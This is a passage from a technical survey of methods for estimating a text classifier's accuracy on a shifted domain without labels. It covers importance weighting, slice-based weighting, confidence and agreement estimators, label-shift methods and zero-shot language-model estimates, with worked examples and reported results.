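$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p_T(x)\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

In the review example, short reviews make up 80% of the source and 40% of the target, and long ones 20% and 60%, so this score is $0.4\log 0.5 + 0.6\log 3 = 0.38$. It would be 0.38 however accurate the classifier is. The accuracy estimate for the same data is 80%, and a user can rely on it only if the covariate shift assumption holds. Maia Polo and colleagues also provide a test of this assumption, but it needs labelled target data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses the term "covariate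 shift" more loosely, for any shift in which the list of possible labels stays the same, which would include concept shift.

Rammouz and colleagues list covariate shift among their baselines but do not include its results in their tables, so evidence on reweighting must come from other studies.

### From source labels to target accuracy

Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for target accuracy by $p_S(x)$ turns it into an average over source inputs:

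$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f) = \sum_x p_T(x)\,P_T\big(y=f(x)\mid x\big) = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,P_T\big(y=f(x)\mid x\big).$$

The ratio is the importance weight, $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Under covariate shift, a given text is as likely to have the label $f(x)$ in one domain as in the other, so $P_S$ can replace $P_T$ in the last factor. The sum is then an average that labelled source data can estimate:

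$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Besides covariate shift, the derivation requires that every text that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, because otherwise it divides by zero.

With $n$ labelled source texts, weights $w_i$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 or 0 for a correct or wrong prediction, the estimate is

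$$\hat A_T = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 even if the weights are somewhat off.

In the review example, a short review has the weight $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and a long one $0.6/0.2 = 3$. The classifier got 760 of the 800 short source reviews right and 140 of the 200 long ones, so

$$\hat A_T = \frac{760 \times 0.5 + 140 \times 3}{800 \times 0.5 + 200 \times 3} = \frac{380 + 420}{1{,}000} = 0.80.$$

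These weights depend only on length, so they give the right answer whenever the classifier's accuracy on short reviews is the same in both domains and so is its accuracy on long reviews. The drift regression requires the same kind of condition for texts with equal scores. Finer weights that also account for wording or topic make the condition more plausible but are harder to estimate.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain, because 200 long reviews now carry 60% of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

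$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.25 + 200 \times 9} = 500.$$

So the 1,000 labelled reviews estimate target accuracy about as precisely as 500 labelled reviews from the target domain would. An accuracy of 80% measured on 500 reviews has a standard error of 1.8 points. The weighted estimate's standard error, calculated directly, is slightly higher, at 2.0 points, because the classifier is least consistent on the heavily weighted long reviews.

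### Estimating the weights

Anyone can count long reviews, but almost every whole review is unique, so counting cannot show how much more frequent it is in the target domain. The usual solution is a domain classifier like the one behind the proxy A-distance. The user mixes source and target texts and trains the domain classifier to output $h(x)$, the probability that a text comes from the target. If there are $n_S$ source texts and $n_T$ target texts in the mix, Bayes' rule gives

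$$\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)} = \frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_S\,p_S(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

Suppose the mix contains the 1,000 source reviews and 1,000 target reviews. Of the 1,200 short reviews, 400 come from the target, so $h$ is 1/3 and the weight is $(1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5$. Of the 800 long reviews, 600 come from the target, so $h$ is 3/4 and the weight is $(3/4)/(1/4) = 3$. With 2,000 target reviews in the mix, the odds would double, but multiplying them by $n_S/n_T = 1/2$ would give the same weights.

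A domain classifier that memorises its training texts will output values near 0 for the source texts it was trained on, however closely they resemble target texts. It is safer to estimate accuracy on source texts that the domain classifier was not trained on. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel et al., 2021) uses half of the labelled source data to learn the weights and the other half to compute the estimate.

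The weights do not depend on the base classifier being evaluated, so a user can compute them once and reuse them for several candidates. The estimates may still differ, because the classifiers make different mistakes on the source data.

### How the estimate fails

Suppose that 10% of target reviews are transcripts of spoken complaints, and the source has none. Reweighting can't account for the transcripts because there are no source examples of them to weight. If the reweighted estimate is 80%, it applies only to the other 90% of the target domain. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if the classifier gets every transcript wrong, to 82%, if it gets them all right. The average of the raw weights is a partial check for this problem. True importance weights average 1 over the source when the source covers the whole target domain, but here they average 0.9. Dividing by the total weight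 removes this difference, so it is worth checking the average first.

Overlap can also disappear because of a feature that is irrelevant to accuracy. Chen, Goel and colleagues simulated such a feature, which was present in every target example but rare in the source. As it became rarer in the source, reweighting by all features eventually produced a larger error than making no adjustment. The tags that Elsahar and Gallé added to every review would have the same effect, because no source review exactly matches a review tagged as target.

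Something like this happens even without a tag, because product names, spelling habits and stock phrases together let a good domain classifier separate two collections of text almost perfectly. Suppose each domain has 1,000 texts, and the domain classifier outputs 0.01 for 990 source texts and 0.90 for the other ten. The 990 texts get a weight of about 0.01 each, and the ten get 9 each. The ten texts then have 90% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 12. If the classifier being evaluated gets one more of those ten wrong, its estimated accuracy falls by nine percentage points.

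A common remedy is to cap the weights, but the cap introduces an error of its own. With a cap of 2 in the review example, long reviews count twice instead of three times, and the estimate becomes

$$\frac{760 \times 0.5 + 140 \times 2}{800 \times 0.5 + 200 \times 2} = 82.5\%.$$

The lower the cap, the closer the estimate moves to the source accuracy of 90%.

The domain classifier's probabilities must also be calibrated. Suppose it is overconfident and doubles every log-odds, so that it outputs 0.2 instead of 1/3 for short reviews and 0.9 instead of 3/4 for long ones. Its domain-classification accuracy is unchanged, because it still assigns every short review to the source and every long one to the target. But the weights are now 0.25 and 9, and the estimate falls from 80% to 72.5%. An underconfident domain classifier makes the weights too similar, which keeps the estimate too close to the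 source accuracy.

Concept shift does not change the weights. In the version of the review example where long lists of faults often come with good ratings, true accuracy is 68%, but the weights stay at 0.5 and 3, the estimate at 80%, and the effective sample size at 500.

### Weighting by slices

Chen, Goel and colleagues deal with missing overlap and with the large number of features by weighting on only a few properties that the user chooses. The user writes *slicing functions*, simple yes-or-no rules such as "the text contains the word *not*" or "the comment mentions a woman". If $g(x)$ is the list of answers for a text, the weight is

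$$w(x) = \frac{p_T\big(g(x)\big)}{p_S\big(g(x)\big)}.$$

The review example does this with a single slice, length. A tag that marks the domain doesn't affect the weights, since no slicing function refers to it. Because slicing functions can be wrong, the method, called Mandoline, also lets the user state how reliable each one is and corrects the weights accordingly.

Slices introduce a new source of error because they must capture every change in the texts that affects accuracy. If the user writes a slice for length but sarcasm also becomes more common, the estimate is biased, and the user cannot measure the bias from unlabelled data.

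The table gives the average error in points of accuracy in four comparisons. The domain-classifier column uses weights based on all features.

| Task and shift | No adjustment | Domain-classifier weights | Slice weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, from 1% to 30% blurry images (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments, different mix of identity groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence inference, one genre to many, three labels | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
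| The same, with two labels merged | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Plain reweighting did best on the toxic comments. Chen, Goel and colleagues created this shift artificially by resampling comments that mention certain groups, so the two domains still overlapped and little else had changed. Replacing the human annotations of these groups with keyword rules did not make the estimates worse, and the error was 0.10 points. The move between inference datasets is more like a real change of domain. Plain reweighting helped a little there with three labels but made the estimates worse with two. With three labels, its largest error across the eight classifiers was 17.9 points, against 5.9 for slice weighting.

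The slices for sentence inference used the base classifier's predicted label and the entropy of its output, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier's own confidence. With entropy slices alone, accuracy estimates for sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews were off by an average of 0.2 points on Amazon reviews, 3.8 on Yelp reviews and 4.7 on tweets. True accuracy on the tweets fell by as much as 23 points.

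On HANS, a harder test, the error of the estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. HANS consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In half of these pairs the second sentence does not follow from the first, compared with 1.7% of similar pairs in the source dataset. With a slice for word overlap alone, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and model entropy reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the domain classifier's prediction reduced it to 0.6. But Chen, Goel and colleagues had first moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the source data. The domain classifier picked out exactly these examples, so the final estimate resembles measuring accuracy on a small labelled sample of the target.

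### Recalibrating confidences for the target

When a few source texts carry most of the weight, each of them counts as entirely right or entirely wrong, which makes the estimate unstable. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use the weights to correct the base classifier's confidence instead. Their method, PAPE, is for classifiers with two classes and has three steps:

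1. Train a domain classifier and compute an importance weight for each labelled source example.
2. Using these weights, fit a curve that converts the base classifier's score into the probability that the true class is positive.
3. Apply the curve to the scores of the target examples, and average the resulting probabilities that each prediction is correct.

If $q_j$ is the converted probability for target example $j$, and $\hat y_j$ is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, the estimate is

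$$\hat A_T = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\Big[\hat y_j\,q_j + (1-\hat y_j)(1-q_j)\Big].$$

Suppose the review classifier reports 90% confidence in every prediction. This is perfectly calibrated on the source data, where 900 of 1,000 predictions are correct. With weights of 0.5 and 3, however, the weighted accuracy is only 80%, so the curve maps 90% confidence to 80%. Ordinary calibration on the source would have left it at 90%. When the scores vary, the curve also smooths over individual right and wrong answers.

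Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy cannot exceed the average calibration error on the target. If the converted probabilities on the target are off by three percentage points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most three points. A small calibration error still depends on covariate shift, overlap and good weights.

The evaluation of PAPE used US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and five types of model. The models were trained on data from 2015, the estimators used labelled data from 2016, and the test data came from 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After filtering, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained, with 36,557 batches. The errors below are in units of the standard error, the amount by which accuracy on a random batch of 2,000 typically varies without shift.

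| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Recalibrate without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Reweight correct and wrong predictions | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

F1 combines the share of positive cases that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Even an exact estimate of the underlying accuracy would be off by about 0.8 in these units, because each batch contains random variation. Plain reweighting therefore removed most of the avoidable error, and PAPE removed a little more. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.9 points, so PAPE's advantage over reweighting is about 0.06 points. That advantage is averaged over many batches in which little had changed. Białek and colleagues found a clearer advantage when accuracy changed a lot.

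They also warn that PAPE works best on data with few features, because both the weights and the curve require more labelled data as the number of features grows. The census results are therefore weak evidence about text classifiers, whose inputs have thousands of possible words.

### Letting labels and features shift together

Covariate shift rules out a change in the frequency of the classes among otherwise identical inputs, and label shift rules out most other changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a compromise called sparse joint shift. The label and a few features, $x_I$, may change together in any way. The remaining features, $x_R$, must keep their distribution once the label and $x_I$ are fixed:

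$$p_T(x_R \mid x_I, y) = p_S(x_R \mid x_I, y).$$

The weight of a source example now depends on its label as well as its features:

$$w(x_I, y) = \frac{p_T(x_I, y)}{p_S(x_I, y)}.$$

The target labels are unknown, so the numerator is too. The method, SEES, searches for weights that make the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. The earlier example with the word "great" shows why this can work. Under label shift, the frequency of that word in the target reviews was enough to determine how many were positive. In sparse joint shift, the features that keep their distribution provide similar clues. Chen, Zaharia and Zou prove that these clues determine the answer if those features differ enough between the classes. In general, the clues are not sufficient if more than half of the features shift.

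In a simulated case, a model predicted whether people would test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, 40% of both young and old people were positive. In the target data, the rates were 50% for the young and 80% for the old, while the age mix stayed the same. An old person with a positive test should therefore get a weight of $0.8/0.4 = 2$, and a young one $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. A label-shift method has to give both the same weight. A covariate-shift method cannot use the test result, so it treats people with the same age and symptoms as equally likely to be positive in both domains.

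The base classifier's true accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, the label-shift method 26.3 and the covariate-shift method 1.58. Chen, Zaharia and Zou built the shift to fit their own assumption, so it is no surprise that SEES came closest, but the covariate-shift method missed about nine tenths of the change.

They also tested real shifts between US states and between years. The table shows the root mean square error in points for a gradient-boosted tree model, averaged over all source-target pairs. SEES-c is the version for continuous features, and SEES-d is for discrete features.

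| Dataset | SEES-c | SEES-d | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c had the lowest error on all three datasets. SEES-d did slightly worse than the label-shift method on the insurance data, although Chen, Zaharia and Zou write that SEES consistently beat both older methods. SEES's errors tended to grow as more features shifted together with the label. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that its method had much lower errors than either version of SEES for linear models when only a few features shifted, and that SEES did worst when performance changed a lot.

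To apply any of these methods to text, the user first has to choose the features. Census data already has columns for age and occupation, but a review is a string of words, so the assumption that only a few features changed means little until the user defines them.

### Separating population changes from data faults

A target domain can also look different because something went wrong with the data. Suppose a software fault cuts off half of the long target reviews after the first sentence. The records now show 70% short reviews and 30% long ones, and reweighting gives

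$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 87.5\%.$$

If the classifier gets 60% of the truncated reviews right, its true accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 77\%.$$

The fault lowered the true accuracy from 80% to 77%, but it raised the estimate to 87.5% because reweighting treats truncated reviews like reviews that were originally short.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When they increased the share of inactive users, reweighting estimated the F1 score with an error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a failed database lookup that recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. Reweighting now had an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming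 no change. In the original data, users with zero activity really were inactive and likely to leave, but many of the new zeros belonged to active users. With both changes, the errors were 0.11 for reweighting and 0.06 for assuming no change.

Their solution is to reproduce the fault on the labelled source data. For the reviews, this means truncating half of the long source reviews in the same way and running the classifier on the result. The user then reweights the source examples to match the target population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and computes accuracy from the source labels. On twelve tabular datasets with simulated missing data, this combined method had an average error of 1.70 points of accuracy, compared with 2.55 for reweighting alone and 3.38 for assuming no change.

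The combined method usually gave the best estimates, but on loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. When four faults occurred at once, the combined method had a lower average error than plain reweighting even when it reproduced only one of them, and the error kept falling as it reproduced more. In a separate twelve-week illustration with the streaming data, it missed a sharp drop in performance in the eighth week. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish why, but the simulated faults had not caused the drop in performance.

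## The classifier's own confidence and agreement

Drift scores and importance weights describe how the texts have changed but ignore the base classifier's confidence on the new texts. A classifier that was 95% confident about most kitchen reviews and is 60% confident about most game reviews is probably making more mistakes on the game reviews. If a comparison leaves out simple estimators based on the classifier's own output, readers could credit an error model with something that the classifier's average confidence would have shown.

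### Four estimators

The classifier gives class $k$ probability $f_k(x)$, and its confidence $c(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$ is the probability of the class it chooses. Suppose a review classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out source reviews right, with an average confidence of 93%, and then labels 1,000 target reviews.

*Average confidence* uses the mean confidence on the target as the accuracy estimate:

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i).$$

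If the classifier's mean confidence on the target reviews is 86%, its estimated accuracy is also 86%. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the target domain, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. It is also right whenever mean confidence equals accuracy, because overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others. But this classifier is already three points overconfident on the source, and there is no reason to expect this to improve on a new domain.

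*Difference of confidences*, or DoC, starts from source accuracy $A_S$ and subtracts the fall in mean confidence from source to target:

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{DoC}} = A_S - (\bar c_S - \bar c_T) = 0.90 - (0.93 - 0.86) = 0.83.$$

It allows the classifier to be overconfident, but only by the same number of points in both domains. A user with labelled data from several shifted domains can relax this condition by fitting a regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence, since a seven-point fall in confidence may correspond to a twelve-point fall in accuracy.

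*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, counts doubtful predictions instead of averaging. It chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate, and then applies the same threshold to the target:

$$P_S\big(c(x) < t\big) = P_S\big(f(x) \neq y\big), \qquad \hat A_{\mathrm{ATC}} = P_T\big(c(x) \ge t\big).$$

The classifier got 100 of the 1,000 source reviews wrong, so $t$ is the 10th percentile of source confidence, say 0.70. If 230 of the 1,000 target reviews have confidence below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 77%.

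The 100 source reviews below the threshold need not be the 100 that the classifier got wrong. Perhaps 60 of them are wrong and 40 are right, while the other 40 mistakes lie above the threshold. The estimate is correct as long as confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers balance, which they do on the source by construction. On the target, the error of the estimate is exactly the imbalance:

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{ATC}} - \mathrm{Acc}_T = P_T(\text{wrong},\, c \ge t) - P_T(\text{right},\, c < t).$$

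If 110 of the 230 doubtful target reviews are right and 150 of the other 770 are wrong, true accuracy is 73%, and the estimate of 77% is four points too high. Only the order of the confidences matters, so they don't have to be true probabilities. Garg and colleagues, who proposed the method, also tried it with negative entropy, a score that uses the probabilities of all classes. With only two classes, both scores rank the texts in the same order and give the same estimate.

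The fourth estimator uses *disagreement* between two copies of the classifier, $f$ and $f'$, which the developers train separately on the same data with different random choices, such as the starting weights. Estimated accuracy is the share of target texts on which the copies agree:

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{agree}} = P_T\big(f(x) = f'(x)\big).$$

If the two copies of the classifier disagree on 190 of the 1,000 target reviews, the estimate is 81%. To see why agreement might equal accuracy, suppose that 80% of all possible copies would call a certain kind of review positive, and that 80% of these reviews really are positive. Two random copies agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A single random copy is right with the same probability, $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so the second copy's label can replace the true label when estimating accuracy. This again assumes calibration on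 the target, but of the copies' votes rather than a single classifier's confidence. Training a second copy also doubles the training compute, and someone who only buys access to a classifier cannot do it.

The estimates so far for the same classifier and the same reviews are 86%, 83%, 77% and 81%. The formulas printed in Garg and colleagues for the first two mix up error and accuracy, so their signs need checking before implementation. As printed, the DoC formula would predict fewer mistakes when confidence falls.

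### Overconfidence on unfamiliar texts

A classifier does not automatically become less confident when a text is unlike its training data. Suppose that a classifier trained on kitchen reviews adds 0.7 to the log-odds that a review is negative for every complaint word. Kitchen reviews rarely have more than two such words, and two make the classifier $\sigma(1.4) = 80\%$ confident. An enthusiastic review of a war game, full of words like "deadly", "brutal" and "crash", might have ten, which would make the classifier $\sigma(7) = 99.9\%$ confident that the review is negative.

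Now suppose that the classifier has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on the source. Of 1,000 target reviews, 800 resemble the source, and the classifier does equally well on them. The other 200 are unfamiliar. It labels them with 99% confidence but gets only 60% right, so its true accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 84\%.$$

Average confidence gives $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.99 = 91.8\%$, and DoC gives the same figure because the classifier was calibrated on the source. Thresholding gives 92%, since 80 of the familiar reviews and none of the unfamiliar ones fall below the threshold. Disagreement would not reveal the problem either, because a second copy of the classifier would probably learn similar weights for the same words and agree with the first on nearly all of the 200 unfamiliar reviews. The three estimates are about two points above the source accuracy,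 although accuracy actually fell by six points.

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant using held-out source data. In this example, temperature scaling would change nothing because the classifier is already calibrated on the source data. Garg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deep networks calibrated on their source data are seldom calibrated on a new domain.

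### The original experiments

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, introduced DoC and tested it on 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted their regressions on artificial corruptions such as blur, then predicted accuracy on six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches. Predictions were off by an average of 23 points when they assumed no change in accuracy, 9.2 when they used average confidence, 7.2 when they used DoC without a regression, and 5.0 when they used DoC with one.

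Distances between datasets predicted accuracy less well than average confidence did. Maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the averages of two datasets over a class of smooth functions, had an error of 10 points. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the classifier's internal representations, also did worse. The proxy A-distance did not significantly improve on assuming that accuracy stays the same. Guillory and colleagues conclude that such distances do not give reliable estimates under natural shifts.

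The distances did contain information about accuracy, however. When the test set consisted of other artificial corruptions, the Fréchet distance and DoC tied for the lowest error, at 3.9 points. The relation between distance and accuracy fitted on blurred images evidently does not hold for sketches. Fitting a line to distances between labelled text domains carries the same risk if the next domain differs in a new way.

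DoC made the predictions worse for two of the eight artificial corruptions, both kinds of blur. The hardest test was ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers collected to make ImageNet classifiers fail. Accuracy there was 87 points lower than on the source. Average confidence was off by 47.6 points and DoC by 38.9. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced DoC's error only to 29.3.

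Garg and colleagues tested thresholding on images and on two text datasets, Amazon reviews and online comments. For the text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The table shows some of their results as MAE in points. Living-17 is an image dataset with broad classes of living things. Classifiers are tested on either the same subtypes as in training or new ones, such as breeds of dog that weren't in the training data. ATC uses the maximum confidence, as in the formula above.

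| Test data | Average confidence, no scaling | Average confidence, scaled | DoC, scaled | Disagreement | ATC, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 16.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 18.3 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

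Thresholding had the lowest error in every row, but it beat scaled average confidence by less than a point on Amazon reviews, and its error on the comments was still seven points. Temperature scaling improved the Amazon estimates more than the choice between the three confidence methods did. Reweighting source examples by the classifier's confidence alone, which is Mandoline with a single slice, gave errors of 2.3 and 10.8 points on the two text datasets, almost the same as DoC.

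Disagreement predicted accuracy reasonably well on images and badly on text, possibly because both copies of the text classifier started from the same pretrained DistilBERT. They may still have made many of the same mistakes after fine-tuning, and copies that share mistakes agree more often than they are right.

New subtypes were hard for every method, and fitting a regression did not solve the problem. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for DoC on familiar subtypes, which lowered its error on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Thresholding without any regression had an error of 10.2 points in the same comparison.

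They also studied thresholding in a toy model with two features. The first always points to the right class, while the second only tends to accompany that class in the source data. They prove that thresholding estimates accuracy correctly however often the second feature points to the wrong class in the target domain. In this model, mistakes and low-confidence predictions occur only where the two features conflict, so if conflicts become twice as common, both counts double and stay equal. The proof assumes that the first feature's distribution within each class doesn't change. If its strongest values disappear from the target domain, thresholding can overestimate accuracy, because fewer correct low-confidence predictions remain to offset the high-confidence mistakes.

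### Calibration, class frequencies and accuracy

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) shows how closely these estimates depend on calibration. Moreo considers three problems for binary classifiers on unlabelled target data: calibrating the classifier, estimating how common each class is (quantification), and predicting accuracy. He proves that a perfect solution to any one also gives a perfect solution to the other two.

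As in PAPE, averaging the calibrated probabilities gives the accuracy. Here the probabilities are calibrated separately for texts labelled positive and texts labelled negative, so the average in each group gives the share of its labels that are correct.

A perfect accuracy predictor likewise gives the class frequencies. Suppose the classifier labels 600 of 1,000 reviews positive and 400 negative, and the predictor shows that 90% of the positive labels and 75% of the negative ones are correct. Then 540 of the reviews labeled positive and 100 of those labeled negative are actually positive, or 64% of all the reviews. Finally, class frequencies give calibration, because the share of positives among texts with the same classifier score is the calibrated probability for that score.

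The proof requires a predictor that is right on every subset of the target data. Real estimators can be accurate for a whole domain but wrong for both groups of labels if the two errors cancel. The equivalence also means that unlabelled data alone cannot determine calibration or class frequencies, just as they cannot determine accuracy.

Moreo then tested the estimators on three pretrained language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. Each classifier learned from a single source, either IMDb user reviews of films, short critics' reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, or Yelp reviews of businesses. For each pair of source and target, he drew 100 samples of 250 reviews, starting with source reviews only and gradually replacing them with target reviews. The table averages his published errors, in points, over the three models.

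| Estimator | From Yelp to film reviews | Other four transfers | All six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 8.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Average confidence | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| DoC | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| ATC | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| LEAP, designed for label shift | 7.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The row for average confidence is a method that Moreo adapted from quantification, which with two classes comes to the same formula.

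The confidence estimators showed nearly all their benefit in the transfers from Yelp to film reviews. In the other four transfers, assuming no change in accuracy worked about as well as any other method. With samples of 250 reviews and 90% accuracy, even an exact estimate of the underlying accuracy would differ from the measured accuracy by about 1.5 points on average.

When BERT was trained on film reviews, average confidence mispredicted its accuracy by 7.5 points and DoC by 2.5, although both use the same target confidences. This would be expected if BERT's confidence was already wrong on the source data, because DoC subtracts that error. Across all transfers, however, the differences between DoC, ATC and average confidence were not statistically significant. None of the methods could fully compensate for the highest levels of shift.

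### Accuracy under label shift

Label shift permits a more direct calculation, like the earlier one with the word "great", because the classifier recognises positive reviews as often as before and mislabels negative ones as often as before. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, use this to estimate the whole table of true and predicted labels on the target, from which a user can compute accuracy, F1 or any similar measure. Let $r$ be the share of positive texts that the classifier labels positive, $u$ the share of negative texts that it labels positive, and $\gamma$ the share of all target texts that it labels positive. If $q$ is the unknown share of positive texts in the target, then

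$$\gamma = rq + u(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{\gamma - u}{r - u}.$$

Accuracy follows from $q$:

$$\hat A_{\mathrm{LEAP}} = q\,r + (1-q)(1-u).$$

Suppose $r = 0.95$, $u = 0.15$ and half of the source reviews are positive, so source accuracy is 90%. After a faulty batch of products, the classifier labels only 31% of reviews positive. The equations give $q = 0.16/0.80 = 0.20$ and an accuracy of $0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.85 = 87\%$. When $r$ and $u$ are close together, dividing by $r - u$ makes $q$ very sensitive to small errors, so Volpi and colleagues replace this step with a stronger estimator of class frequencies. With more classes there are more equations than unknowns, and their best version, O-LEAP, searches for the table that comes closest to satisfying all of them.

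They tested it on 53 tabular datasets with five types of classifier. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 test samples of 100 examples, with random class frequencies. O-LEAP had the lowest error on average, and DoC was the best of the older methods. The samples satisfied the label shift assumption by design, which favoured LEAP. They also favoured DoC, because the researchers had fitted its regression to source samples with class frequencies varied in the same way.

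Moreo's own label-shift experiments, again on tabular data, had similar results. The average ranks among eleven methods were 4.05 for LEAP, 4.17 for DoC, 5.65 for ATC and 7.15 for assuming no change. But in his experiments on text under covariate shift, LEAP was not significantly better than assuming no change. These results support using LEAP when a user expects the same kinds of reviews with more complaints, but not when the user is moving from restaurant reviews to film reviews. DoC is the safer choice when the type of shift is unclear, since it was among the best methods in both experiments.

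Volpi and colleagues also checked whether the estimates have reliable margins of error. They recomputed each estimate on 500 random resamples of the test data and used the spread as a confidence interval. O-LEAP's intervals were narrower than DoC's, but with both methods the true accuracy fell outside the interval too often. Resampling measures an estimate's random variation but not any bias in the method, which is the same in every resample.

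### Confidence and dispersity

Deng and colleagues add a second signal, which they call dispersity: how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. A classifier that labels every text positive with 99% confidence may have stopped responding to the texts at all, and average confidence would not reveal it. In 2023 they proposed combining both signals in the nuclear norm. The predicted probabilities form a matrix $M$ with one row per text and one column per class, and the norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values $s_j$, which measure how strongly its rows extend in independent directions. For $n$ texts and $K$ classes, with $n \ge K$, dividing by the largest possible value gives

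$$\frac{\lVert M \rVert_*}{\sqrt{nK}} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

With two classes, this score is 1 if the classifier is certain about every text and assigns half of them to each class. It falls to 0.71 if the classifier is certain that every text is positive, and to 0.50 if it gives both classes a probability of one half for every text. Converting the score into an accuracy estimate requires a regression.

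Label shift can make this score misleading. If 90% of the target texts are positive and the classifier labels every text correctly with full certainty, it scores only 0.89. An equally certain classifier that splits the texts evenly between positive and negative scores higher, even if it gets many of them wrong. Volpi and colleagues count the nuclear norm among the weaker of the older methods in their experiments, where the class frequencies changed from sample to sample.

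## Zero-shot prompting of a language model

A large language model is trained on many kinds of text, such as war-game reviews and tweets from Miami, that are absent from the training data of a classifier trained on kitchen reviews. Zero-shot prompting uses this broader training to estimate the classifier's accuracy on a new domain. The name covers three procedures. In *confidence averaging*, which Rammouz and colleagues use, the language model labels each target text, and the estimate is its average confidence in those labels. In *label comparison*, the language model also labels each text, but the estimate is the share of texts to which the base classifier gives the same label. In *label checking*, the language model is given each text with the base classifier's label and answers whether the label is right. The estimate is the share of labels it judges to be right.

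### Confidence averaging

This applies the average-confidence formula to the language model instead of the base classifier, so every base classifier gets the same estimate. Suppose the language model labels 85% of the target reviews correctly, with an average confidence of 93%. A base classifier with 80% accuracy and another with 60% accuracy then both get an estimate of 93%. With $\hat A$ for the estimate, $a$ for the base classifier's accuracy and $b$ for the language model's, the error is

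$$\hat A - a = (\hat A - b) + (b - a).$$

The first bracket is the language model's overconfidence, here eight points. The second is its advantage over the base classifier, which is five points for the better classifier and 25 for the worse one. The estimate is therefore 13 and 33 points too high, respectively.

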